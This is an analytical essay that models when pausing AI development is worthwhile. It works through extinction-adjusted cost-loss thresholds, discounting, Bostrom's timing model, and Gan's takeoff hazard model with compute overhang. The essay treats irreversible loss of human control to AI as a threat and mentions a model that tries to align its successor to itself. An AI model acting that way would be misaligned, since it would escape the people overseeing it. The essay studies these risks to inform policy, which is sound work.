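The threshold for this case does not come from the insurance literature, but a short derivation gives it. Let survival without a pause have a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A pause costs a share k of the value of surviving, so survival with a pause is worth 1 − k. Let p be the probability of extinction without a pause, and let the pause prevent a fraction f of those extinctions. The expected values are:

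- not pausing: 1 − p
- pausing: (1 − p + fp)(1 − k)

Pausing is better when (1 − p + fp)(1 − k) > 1 − p. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives

p > k/(k + f(1 − k))

With k = 0.05, the thresholds compare with those of the ordinary formula as follows:

| Effectiveness f | Ordinary threshold | Extinction threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 17% |
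| 0.1 | 50% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 51% |
| 0.04 | never act | 57% |
| 0.01 | never act | 84% |

The correction is negligible for a fairly effective pause but large for a weak one. Any pause with some effectiveness is still not ruled out for at least some probabilities.

The "never act" region disappears because a failed pause doesn't reduce the final value of a world that goes extinct anyway. If 60 of 100 equally likely worlds would end in extinction without a pause, a pause with f = 0.04 saves 2.4 of them. Then 42.4 worlds survive, each worth 95% as much as before, for a total value of 40.3, slightly more than the 40 from not pausing. The ordinary formula would also count the cost of pausing in the 57.6 worlds that the pause fails to save, making the total cost greater than the benefit. If extinction is certain without a pause, not pausing is worth nothing, so even a 1% chance of survival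 is an improvement.

The extinction threshold is a special case of the formula for a pause whose cost differs between a genuine takeoff and a false alarm. When extinction would otherwise happen, the cost counts only if the pause works, so it averages fk. In the other worlds, the cost is k. Setting L = 1, C1 = fk and C0 = k in the formula gives the extinction threshold. Peter describes a similar arrangement for lawyers who charge a fee only if they win.

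In this formula p is the overall probability of extinction. If the signs have a 12% chance of being genuine and a genuine takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in extinction, p is 9%. Comparing 9% with the threshold does not count the 75% twice, as long as k is a share of the full value of survival. If the average loss in a genuine takeoff is 100, survival is worth 100/0.75, or about 133. With a cost of 5, k is 5/133, or about 3.75%. With f = 0.5 the threshold is 7.2%, which is below 9%, so pausing is better.

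Risk aversion now lowers the threshold. The worst outcome is extinction with or without a pause, so a cautious person can no longer improve it by refusing to pause. Suppose a risk-averse person values outcomes by their square root. Giving up 5% of the value of survival then lowers their utility by only 2.5%, and the threshold at f = 0.04 falls from 57% to 39%.

### Whether costs count in lost worlds

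Economists have studied the same premise for individuals. *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996) describes the dead-anyway effect, in which people at high risk of death will pay more to reduce that risk because they would probably lose the use of the money anyway. Someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure.

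Pratt and Zeckhauser use the example of Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun. People say they would pay more to remove the only bullet than to reduce four bullets to three, but Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that a rational player should pay more to go from four to three. Under the extinction formula, removing the only bullet is worth up to a sixth of the value of surviving, and removing one of four is worth up to a third.

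The premise has exceptions for individuals. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that people who care about their heirs may value money more if they die, which is one reason to buy life insurance. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) adds that the argument assumes people cannot buy annuities or life insurance, which would let them shift money between outcomes where they live and outcomes where they die. Neither exception carries over easily to human extinction, which leaves no human heirs and no insurer to pay them.

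Pratt and Zeckhauser also warn governments against spending as much to reduce a risk as a person at high risk would, because public money comes from people who will mostly survive and have other uses for it. That warning has less force when everyone shares the same risk, as with extinction. It would still apply to a pause whose costs fell mainly on people who were not in danger.

Timing is a more serious problem for the premise. Some of the harm from a pause occurs before people know whether it has worked, and that harm counts even if extinction follows. If a patient dies during a pause and a new drug would have saved them, they lose the time they would have had before the catastrophe.

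In the model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), people bear the whole cost before the outcome, giving up consumption for about ten years, after which extinction either happens or does not. If the risk is 1% and spending could eliminate half of it, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. But the best amount is zero in about a third of the simulations, where the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it.

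Many of those zeros occur at low risks, where acting would not be worthwhile under the extinction formula either. But when the money is spent early, protection must again reach a minimum effectiveness to be worthwhile, whatever the level of risk. Under Jones's approximate condition, with his other baseline figures, no spending would be justified if it could eliminate less than about 0.2% of the risk, even if extinction were otherwise certain. The minimum is this low because he values the average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption.

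The extinction formula can include both kinds of cost. Let a be the part of k that people bear in every world, before the outcome, and b the part that only survivors bear. The value of pausing becomes (1 − p + fp)(1 − b) − a, and the threshold is

p* = k/(b + f(1 − b))

If all of the cost comes late, b = k and this is the extinction threshold. If all of it comes early, b = 0 and this is the ordinary k/f. The pause must also have an effectiveness above a/(1 − b) to be worthwhile at any probability. With k = 0.05, the results are:

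| Share of the cost paid early | Threshold at f = 0.04 | Minimum effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | none |
| A fifth | 64% | 1.0% |
| Half | 78% | 2.6% |
| All | never act | 5% |

The "never act" region therefore shrinks whenever some of the cost comes late, but it disappears completely only if all of the cost does. Most of the cost of an AI pause might come late. If a takeoff would cause extinction within a year or two, people would die before AI had delivered most of the cures and growth that a pause delays. If the danger would take decades to arrive, people would lose many of those benefits to the pause first, and the ordinary formula would be more accurate.

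The ordinary formula also works better for catastrophes that people survive. If AI irreversibly seized power, billions of survivors might be worse off because a failed pause had delayed a cure or left them poorer. Their losses belong in the calculation, so a sufficiently weak pause could again do more harm than good, however likely the catastrophe was.

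## A pause that only postpones the danger

If the danger is as great when a pause ends as when it began, the pause has only delayed the loss.

Let D be the length of the delay in years and ρ the share of the danger that people remove during it, mainly through safety research. Let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a loss counts for less because it comes later. Without a pause, a genuine takeoff causes an average loss of L. With one, the average loss is (1 − ρ)L, and it comes D years later, which multiplies its present value by exp(−rD). The fraction averted is therefore

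f = 1 − (1 − ρ)exp(−rD)

If r and ρ are both zero, f is zero. The same loss comes later and counts just as much, so a pause of any length is not worth even a small cost.

A pause of two years that costs 5, against a loss of 100, gives these thresholds:

| Share of danger removed, ρ | f with r = 0 | Threshold with r = 0 | f with r = 3% | Threshold with r = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never act | 0.058 | 86% |
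| 0.04 | 0.04 | never act | 0.096 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.15 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 17% | 0.34 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.53 | 9% |

The discount rate determines whether a pause is worthwhile when the pause only postpones the danger, but it has little effect once people remove a third of the danger in the meantime. With r = 3% and ρ = 0, a one-year pause at the same cost has an effectiveness f of 0.03, which is below the minimum of 0.05, so it is never worthwhile.

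Postponing a loss of 100 by one year is worth about 3, a year's interest at 3%. A longer delay doesn't help if its cost grows with it. A pure delay of four years that costs 10 has a threshold of 88%, slightly higher than the threshold for a two-year delay that costs 5.

### What could justify a discount rate

If a catastrophe would destroy a steady flow of value, such as years of human life, 1 − exp(−rD) is the share of that flow's present value that falls within the delay. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the next two years account for 5.8% of it. There are at least three reasons for giving the near future such a large share.

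One reason to value a delay is pure time preference, which means caring less about a harm simply because it is further off. Someone with a 3% annual rate counts a death two years from now as 6% less bad than a death today. Many people would reject such discounting for a catastrophe. Even if we accept it, the pause is worthwhile at that rate only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 86%. At 1.5%, two years of delay alone avert only 3% of the loss, and no probability is high enough to justify the pause.

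A higher rate also makes the pause more expensive, because most of its cost is the delay of AI's benefits. Let B be the present value of those benefits if they start now. Delaying them by D years costs B(1 − exp(−rD)), so the threshold for a pause that removes no danger is

p* = B(1 − exp(−rD)) / [L(1 − exp(−rD))] = B/L

A pause that delays the benefits and the danger by the same number of years is worthwhile only if the expected loss, pL, exceeds the benefits, and in that case it would be better never to resume. The discount rate and the length of the pause don't affect this condition because they cancel.

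A less controversial reason is that living people gain years of life. If everyone would otherwise die in a catastrophe this year, a two-year delay gives them up to two more years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. On those figures, a delay of D years preserves a fraction 1 − exp(−D/40) of their remaining life, equivalent to a 2.5% discount rate. Two years preserve 4.9%, just under the 5% minimum in the running example. But this counts the loss as 40 years per person. If successful AI would have let people live for 1,400 years, as Bostrom also assumes, the same two years are only 0.14% of the loss. Counting future generations would make the share even smaller.

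The remaining reason is that another catastrophe might come first. If humanity would probably not survive long anyway, the next two years are a larger part of its future. But to justify a discount rate of 3%, the chance of another catastrophe ending civilisation would have to be 3% each year, or 95% over a century. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks together.

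High background risks could also be a reason not to wait, since a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might remove them. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, from a starting level of 50%. Delay then reduces total risk as long as the other dangers that AI could prevent add less than a point a year. But two years of this research remove only 2 points of 50, so ρ is 0.04. As the table shows, that is too low to justify a pause costing 5 unless the decision-maker also discounts the future. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two kinds of danger and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

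### The timing that suits people alive today

Bostrom asks which launch date for superintelligence would be best if we consider only people who already exist. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure disease and ageing, so people would also die because of a delay.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. It assumes that people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the cure for ageing, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence extended life expectancy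 only from 40 years to 60.

A second model allows for waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and P₀ the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. Safety work reduces that chance at a continuous rate s. Launching after t years gives a life expectancy of

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − P₀exp(−st))/m₁

The first term is the life people have before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. With an initial risk of 50%, a two-year delay has these effects:

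| | Life expectancy |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 700 years |
| Launch in two years, no safety progress | 668 years |
| Launch in two years, risk falling 10% a year | 794 years |

Pure delay reduces life expectancy by 32 years, because about 5% of people die before the launch and the extra two years of ordinary life offset little of that loss. In this model, pure delay helps only if the initial risk is above 97%, the same level at which never launching is best. But if safety progresses at 10% a year, ρ is 0.19 after two years and the delay is clearly worthwhile.

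The best moment to launch is when another year of safety work would save fewer expected years of life than people would lose by dying in the meantime. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives

t* = (1/s) × ln[P₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or an immediate launch if this is negative. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 5% | 8.8 years |
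| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Waiting loses more lives than it saves when safety work achieves very little, and the work is soon done when it goes very fast, so the best delay is longest at rates in between. A lower initial risk shortens it sharply. With risk falling 10% a year, the best delay is eight months for an initial risk of 20% and zero for one of 5%. The model's best delay can still end in a very dangerous launch, which in the 9.4-year case has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

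Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3%, which lengthens the best delay because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life more than the value of the next few decades. But if life after a successful launch would also be much better, discounting can shorten the delay, since impatient people want the improvement sooner. Risk aversion lengthens the delay, and an anti-ageing treatment that arrived without superintelligence could lengthen it a great deal. If the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, Bostrom estimates that waiting 50 years would add less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now.

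He also expects safety work to go fastest after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the system itself. In his models, the best policy is often to pause for months or a few years at that point, and in many cases to develop faster beforehand. By this reasoning, an earlier pause leads to as many deaths per year and removes less danger.

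### Objections to the timing model

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for speed, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people whose interests the model is supposed to represent, and at 58 he sees the race towards superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* accepts the arithmetic but argues that it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and expects people to quote it loosely to argue for acceleration. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the standpoint as the whole truth, and that it may be one part of a more complex view. The paper says that its analysis does not support any particular policy. In his preface to the online version, Bostrom says he had also planned to examine the timing that minimises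 existential risk, but left it out because of length.

The omission greatly affects the value of delay. If most of what is at stake belongs to future generations, waiting a few years loses very little of it, and even a small reduction in risk can justify the wait. Bostrom made that argument himself in 2003, showing that very long delays could in theory be best if they made extinction less likely. The two standpoints differ mainly in C rather than f. Safety progress removes the same share of the danger on both, but the deaths of people who miss the cures make C much larger when future generations are left out.

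Even for existing people, average life expectancy is a questionable measure. Bostrom notes that the risk in his models can stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. On that reading, a launch would be worthwhile in the simplest model even if it killed 96.9% of people and the other 3.1% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 43 years instead of 40. Accounting for diminishing returns to extra years, with the curvature Bostrom takes from health economics, lowers the maximum acceptable share of deaths only from about 97% to about 93%.

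He also doesn't estimate how likely a life-extending medical breakthrough is without superintelligence, so his main results in effect assume that there won't be one. He shows that such a breakthrough would justify longer delays.

If these objections are right, waiting does less harm or the catastrophe would be worse, but a pause must still reduce the danger, not just delay it, to be worth much.

### Protection that has to be bought again

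Fruit growers have a similar problem, because burning fuel one night does not protect the blossom from frost on a later night. Murphy, Katz, Winkler and Hsu built a dynamic cost–loss model for such cases in 1985. Wilks explains in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that the grower can lose the crop only once, and that the solution starts with the last night and works backwards.

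On the last night the classic rule applies, and the grower should protect the crop if p > C/L. On the night before, the grower has to think about what comes next. Let V be the expected expense on later nights if the crop survives tonight. Then the expected expenses are:

- protecting tonight: C + V
- not protecting tonight: pL + (1 − p)V

Protecting is better when C < p(L − V), so the threshold is

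p* = C/(L − V)

The saving is L − V rather than L, because a crop that survives tonight will need protection again or face the next frost. Quiroga and Cerdá (2009), in *Optimal crop protection against climate risk in a dynamic cost-loss decision-making model*, solve the problem for any number of nights with the same chance of frost. Their result amounts to protecting when p > C/(L − mC), where m is the number of nights still to come. With C = 5 and L = 100:

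| Nights still to come | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 15 | 20% |
| 18 | 50% |

With thirty nights to go and a 10% chance of frost on each, the best policy is to leave the crop unprotected for the first twenty nights and then, if it has survived, protect it for the last ten. Protecting it on all thirty would cost 150, more than the crop is worth. *Analysing the economic value of meteorological information* (Cerdá and Quiroga, 2015) shows that with two periods and no forecasts, it is never best to protect in the first and not in the second, so a grower who won't keep paying for protection is better off not starting.

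The threshold C/(L − V) equals C/(fL) when f = 1 − V/L. In the postponement formula, V, the loss remaining after the pause, is (1 − ρ)L × exp(−rD). This remaining loss is a bigger problem for a halted takeoff than for frost, because tomorrow night will probably be mild, but a genuine takeoff that nobody has made safer will still be dangerous when the pause ends.

If the danger never diminishes, the alternative to accepting it is to keep renewing the pause. At a 3% discount rate, paying 5 every two years forever has a present value of 5/(1 − exp(−0.06)), or about 86. If nobody ever finds out whether the signs were genuine, the threshold for this permanent pause is 86%, the same as for a single two-year delay, so the option to renew has no value. If the first pause reveals whether they were, developers can resume after a false alarm and renew the pause only when the takeoff is real. The later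 renewals then have a present value of about 81, so V is 81 and the threshold falls to 5/19, or 26%.

In 1988, Epstein and Murphy extended the 1985 model to weather that tends to persist from one day to the next. *Dynamic Cost Loss Ratio Decision-Making Model with an Autocorrelated Climate Variable* (Katz, 1993) uses an endless series of decisions with discounting and finds that a decision-maker who wrongly treats the days as independent can incur unnecessary expense. Treating the months of an AI pause as independent would be the same mistake, because a danger that is real this month will almost certainly be real next month.

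### A pause that can be used only once

These growers can buy fuel every night, but the developers and governments that pause AI may not be able to do it twice. Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire if it comes too early, because people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. A company that pauses alone also uses up its lead over its rivals.

Using the only pause now therefore also gives up the value it would have had later. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) study a related choice in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, where the organiser of a Saturday event can cancel cheaply on Thursday or pay more to cancel on Friday with a better forecast. They value the option to act at pL − C when that is positive and at zero otherwise, because nobody has to use an option that would lose money. The value of keeping the option depends on how much the next forecast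 is likely to differ from the present one.

Suppose there will be two dangers, each with its own warning signs, and only one pause is available. The pause costs 5 and fully averts whichever danger it is used against. The signs of the second danger are equally likely to indicate a 2% or a 40% chance of a loss of 100. Let A be the expected loss from the second danger if the pause has already been used, and M the expected expense from that danger if the pause is still available.

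- A = (2 + 40)/2 = 21
- M = (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, since the pause is worth using only on the stronger sign

Pausing now has an expected expense of C + A. Saving the pause has one of pL + (1 − p)M. Pausing now is better when

p > (C + A − M)/(L − M) = 22.5/96.5 = 23%

If the pause were available both times, the threshold would be 5/96.5, or 5.2%. Having only one pause makes it more than four times as high. At a 10% chance that the present signs are genuine, pausing now has an expected expense of 26, and saving the pause about 13. Pausing now gives up the value of having the pause in reserve, A − M = 17.5, which raises the threshold even though the pause costs no more and works as well as before. The example's assumption that the first danger never comes back also favors pausing early.

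Saving the pause makes sense only if a stronger sign would come in time to use the pause. If half of the 40% dangers arrive without usable warning, M rises to 12.25 and the threshold for pausing immediately falls from 23% to 16%. If none of the later dangers gave usable warning, a saved pause would be worth nothing, and the threshold would be about 6%.

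## What a temporary pause does to the risk of catastrophe

The calculations so far took ρ, the share of the danger that people remove during a pause, as given and assumed that the pause itself is safe. But a company that halts its research still has its most advanced model, which could cause a catastrophe during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models both the danger a pause removes and the danger it adds.

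### State hazard and step hazard

The model follows one AI lab through a takeoff, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The lab divides its computing power, or compute, among three uses. In the main scenario, 50% goes to research that raises capability, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

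Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) measures how much the lab's own models speed up that research. φ increases tenfold over the takeoff. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes it less likely. The hazard, or chance per month of a catastrophe, is

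hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of capability F. The second comes from the step hazard, k(F), the danger of each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Adding 0.69 to S halves both.

If the takeoff takes twice as long and safety knowledge stays the same, the lab spends twice as long with each model, so the total state hazard doubles. The total step hazard does not change, because the lab still makes the same advances. During a complete halt there is no step hazard, but the state hazard of the current model continues.

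Adding up the hazard over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386.

### The value of a month

Suppose the lab pauses and then continues along its original path at its original pace. Three quantities determine whether the pause helps:

- A is the hazard still ahead, meaning the cumulative hazard from now to the end of the takeoff.
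- m is the amount of safety knowledge the lab gains per month of pause.
- w is the hazard of standing still, which is the current model's state hazard after allowing for existing safety knowledge.

A month of pause lowers every later hazard by a fraction of roughly m, which saves mA. It also exposes the world to the current model for another month, which adds w. The value of the month is therefore

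mA − w

In a longer pause of δ months, the lab gains mδ of knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by exp(−mδ) and saves (1 − exp(−mδ)) × A. The hazard of standing still also falls as knowledge grows, so the exposure adds up to w × (1 − exp(−mδ))/m. Subtracting the exposure from the saving gives

reduction in H = [(1 − exp(−mδ))/m] × (mA − w)

The factor in square brackets is always positive. A twelve-month pause therefore lowers the risk only if mA is greater than w when it begins.

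At the start of Gan's scenario, A is 1.386, m is 0.0861 and w is only 0.0024, so a pause initially lowers H by 0.117 per month. Twelve months lower it by 0.875, equivalent to about 7.5 months at the initial rate, because each month of learning leaves less danger for the next to remove. H falls to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

The same formulas give these results for twelve-month pauses that begin later:

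| Pause begins | Hazard removed per month, mA | Hazard of standing still, w | Value of a month | Risk with pause | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% | 0.47 |
| Month 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% | 0.31 |
| Month 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Month 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% | −0.20 |

The value of a month of pause becomes negative at month 15.9. By then the lab has a dangerous model, and new knowledge has less future danger to reduce. The last row is the first case so far in which acting adds to the loss, because a pause at month 17 holds the world for a year at a capability level the lab would otherwise have passed through in days.

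### What a twelve-month pause averts

The fall from 75% to 40% is an input to the model. Both figures are the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgements, and the 40% was for its cap on company risk. Gan assumes that a twelve-month pause at the start, with compute standing still, would achieve the same reduction. He then solves for the rate of safety progress that would produce it, which is an 8.3% fall per month in all later hazard. The resulting f of 0.47 is therefore derived from the AI Futures Project's judgement and is not independent evidence for it.

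When Gan models a cap on monthly hazard directly, with the same year of delay, the risk falls only to about 64%. His cap can only slow the lab down and move compute to safety research, whereas the AI Futures Project expects assessors to reward other precautions too, such as closer monitoring or safer but less efficient designs.

The model's other results depend on how safety research responds to extra compute. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety progress needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns from the models it already uses. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. If the lab moves its research compute to safety during the pause, that share rises from 5% to 55%, but safety progress becomes only 2.16 times as fast. That still cuts the risk to 15%, so f is 0.80.

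The risk falls to 15% only if the lab resumes at its original pace, even though its compute quadruples during the year. If it again spends half of its compute on capability research, it advances faster and has less time to learn, and the risk is 20%. The simplest halt, in which the lab uses all its compute to serve customers, reduces the risk much less because the lab learns at only half the usual speed.

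With the usual cost of 5 and loss of 100, the thresholds are:

| Twelve-month pause | Begins | Risk | f | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual safety research, then original pace | Month 0 | 40% | 0.47 | 11% |
| Research compute moves to safety, then original pace | Month 0 | 15% | 0.80 | 6% |
| Research compute moves to safety, then faster pace | Month 1.5 | 20% | 0.73 | 7% |
| All compute serves customers, then faster pace | Month 10 | 63% | 0.16 | 30% |

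A lab could go further by spending all of its compute on safety for a year, then resuming at the original pace and putting all spare compute into safety. This reduces the risk to 2%, so f is 0.97. But customers would receive nothing for 30 months, so this pause would probably cost much more than 5.

The threshold is 30% or 7% depending on how the lab uses its freed compute, but regulators may find that use hard to control. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability, and companies to know far more than a regulator about which is which. It suggests requiring companies to publish the work, so that any advance in capability also helps their competitors. In Gan's model, if a fifth of safety compute in effect advances capability, f falls from 0.73 to 0.65.

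Many people would also reject the starting figure of 75%. Gan cites a 2022 estimate of 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Suppose the same pause reduces H in the same proportion, but the risk at full speed is lower:

| Risk at full speed | Risk with pause | f | Average loss L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
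| 75% | 40% | 0.47 | 100 | 11% |
| 25% | 10% | 0.60 | 33 | 25% |
| 10% | 4% | 0.62 | 13 | 61% |

The fraction averted is higher when the initial risk is lower, because at high risk a world that escapes catastrophe in one month often suffers it in another. But as the initial risk falls, the average loss shrinks much faster than this fraction grows, so a lower estimate of the danger still weakens the case for a pause.

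### When a pause adds to the danger

If nobody learns anything about safety during a pause, m is zero and the pause only adds δw to the cumulative hazard. A one-year pause at the start adds 0.028, which raises the risk from 75% to 75.7%. A one-year pause that begins at month 15 adds 0.62 and raises the risk to 87%, so f is −0.15. No probability of a takeoff could justify either pause, because each raises the risk of catastrophe if the takeoff is genuine.

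*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a related argument about technology in general. If the danger depends only on the level of technology, faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level, unless catastrophe is certain either way. Stopping forever at a level with any danger makes a catastrophe inevitable. A revised version of the paper (2025) finds that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper in the business newsletter 2PM, applies this reasoning to calls for an AI pause and concludes that a pause "merely increases exposure time".

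That conclusion does not follow for a pause that allows safety research to continue. The basic result assumes that everything affecting the danger speeds up or slows down together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample. Suppose the hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is now the level of technology and the denominator represents safety measures that improve with calendar time. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and civilisation has about a one in seven chance of surviving indefinitely. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Slower progress is safer in this example because safety measures have more time to improve before technology reaches any given level.

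An early pause can reduce the risk of catastrophe even if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, compute keeps growing while the lab waits, so the lab moves faster when it resumes. After a twelve-month pause at the start, it completes the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18. It spends an extra year with a fairly safe model and less time with each of the dangerous ones.

The extra year adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, and the faster takeoff subtracts 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, so f is 0.06. At a cost of 5, the pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of a genuine takeoff exceeded 79%.

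The benefit disappears for pauses that begin after month 12.8, because by then the lab's model is too dangerous. A useless pause that begins at month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points (f = −0.10). An early pause helps only because the state hazard rises with capability. If the hazard were the same at every capability level, the risk would depend only on the total length of the takeoff, which any pause would increase.

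Slowing down is worse than an early halt when safety research is useless. In Gan's model, minimum compute shares for customers and safety research leave 7.7% for capability research and stretch the takeoff to 30 months. The lab then spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones, so the risk of catastrophe rises by 5.4 points. If the lab must use older models for its research, most of the delay comes late in the takeoff and the risk rises by 16.8 points.

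### The compute-overhang objection

A common objection to a pause is that it could create a compute overhang, meaning computing capacity that accumulates during the pause and allows a faster takeoff once it ends. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, and notes that better algorithms could accumulate too. With a faster takeoff, people would also have less time to learn from weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. The AI Futures Project worries that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed.

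Gan's favourable result for a useless pause assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. If the lab goes twice as fast, the step hazard per month doubles, but the lab is exposed to it for half as long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a more general case, where the hazard per month rises with speed to the power ζ. Going twice as fast then multiplies the danger of each step by 2^(ζ − 1). Speed makes no difference if ζ is 1, and it makes each step more dangerous if ζ is higher. ζ could be above 1 if haste left less time to test one model before using it to build the next.

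Putting this exponent into Gan's scenario, with the full-speed hazard unchanged, roughly tests the objection. After a useless twelve-month pause at the start, the lab resumes at twice full speed and is still 35% faster than full speed at the end. If ζ is 2, the extra speed adds 0.287 to the step hazard, more than the net 0.173 that the pause removes from the state hazard, so the risk rises to 78%. The break-even value of ζ is about 1.6, and nobody knows whether the true value is higher or lower.

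When safety research is productive, an overhang does harm even if ζ is 1. The overhang accounts for most of the difference between the 15% and 20% risks after a pause that moves research compute to safety, because a lab that advances faster learns less on the way. But a regulator could prevent the faster takeoff without destroying any chips. After a year's pause, the lab can follow its original path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, so an enforceable limit on research compute would be enough. The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for the case where an agreement collapses, which would leave nobody to enforce the limit.

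### Pausing early or late in a takeoff

An early pause protects more of the takeoff, but a later one might teach the lab more, because stronger models could make safety research more productive and knowledge about weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan tests both effects for a twelve-month pause in which the lab moves research compute to safety and then resumes its original pace.

| Safety research with the strongest models | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start | f if the pause begins at once | f at the best start |
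|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at first | All | Month 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three times as productive | All | Month 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| As productive as at first | Half | Month 2.1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Three times as productive | Half | Month 9.2 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if both conditions hold, and even then the gain is small. At a cost of 5, choosing the best start lowers the threshold from 8.4% to 7.8%. By month 9.2, the lab has covered only 18% of the capability range. A pause then produces about 39% more knowledge that is still useful later, but it comes too late to reduce the hazard of the first nine months. If the takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18, the best start in the last case moves to month 26, and waiting cuts the risk by a further six percentage points.

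The dates also limit how long a decision-maker can wait for better evidence. If the signs of a takeoff have a 20% chance of being genuine, pausing at once with the usual amount of safety research has an expected expense of 15.7. Waiting for certainty has a lower expected expense only if certainty comes within about 13 months of the start of the takeoff. After month 15.9, learning for certain that the takeoff is genuine is a reason not to begin this kind of pause.

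Bostrom and the AI Futures Project see more value in slowing down late than early. The AI Futures Project argues that smarter AI systems will be more useful for alignment and governance. In Bostrom's model, safety progress is fastest just before deployment. This period lasts only weeks or months and is followed by about a year of fast progress, then a slower period.

Part of the disagreement is about w, the hazard of standing still. In Bostrom's model, a finished system waiting in the lab poses no risk of takeover. Gan's formula gives some idea of how well the lab would have to contain it. At month 17, a month of ordinary safety research removes 0.057 of hazard and standing still adds 0.183, so containment would have to cut w by more than two-thirds before a pause reduced the risk. A lab might do this by withdrawing a suspect model from use, which the AI Futures Project recommends if developers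 catch the model trying to align its successor to itself. A late pause that leaves the most dangerous model running is much harder to justify.

### How productive safety research is

Gan also varies the productivity of safety research while keeping the full-speed risk at 75%. The table shows the resulting f for two kinds of twelve-month pause, both followed by a faster takeoff, with the threshold for a cost of 5 in brackets.

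| Productivity | Research compute moves to safety | All compute serves customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the fitted rate | 0.87 (6%) | 0.22 (22%) |
| Fitted rate | 0.73 (7%) | 0.16 (30%) |
| Half | 0.47 (11%) | 0.11 (46%) |
| A quarter | 0.28 (18%) | 0.09 (59%) |
| None | 0.06 (77%) | just under 0.05 (never act) |

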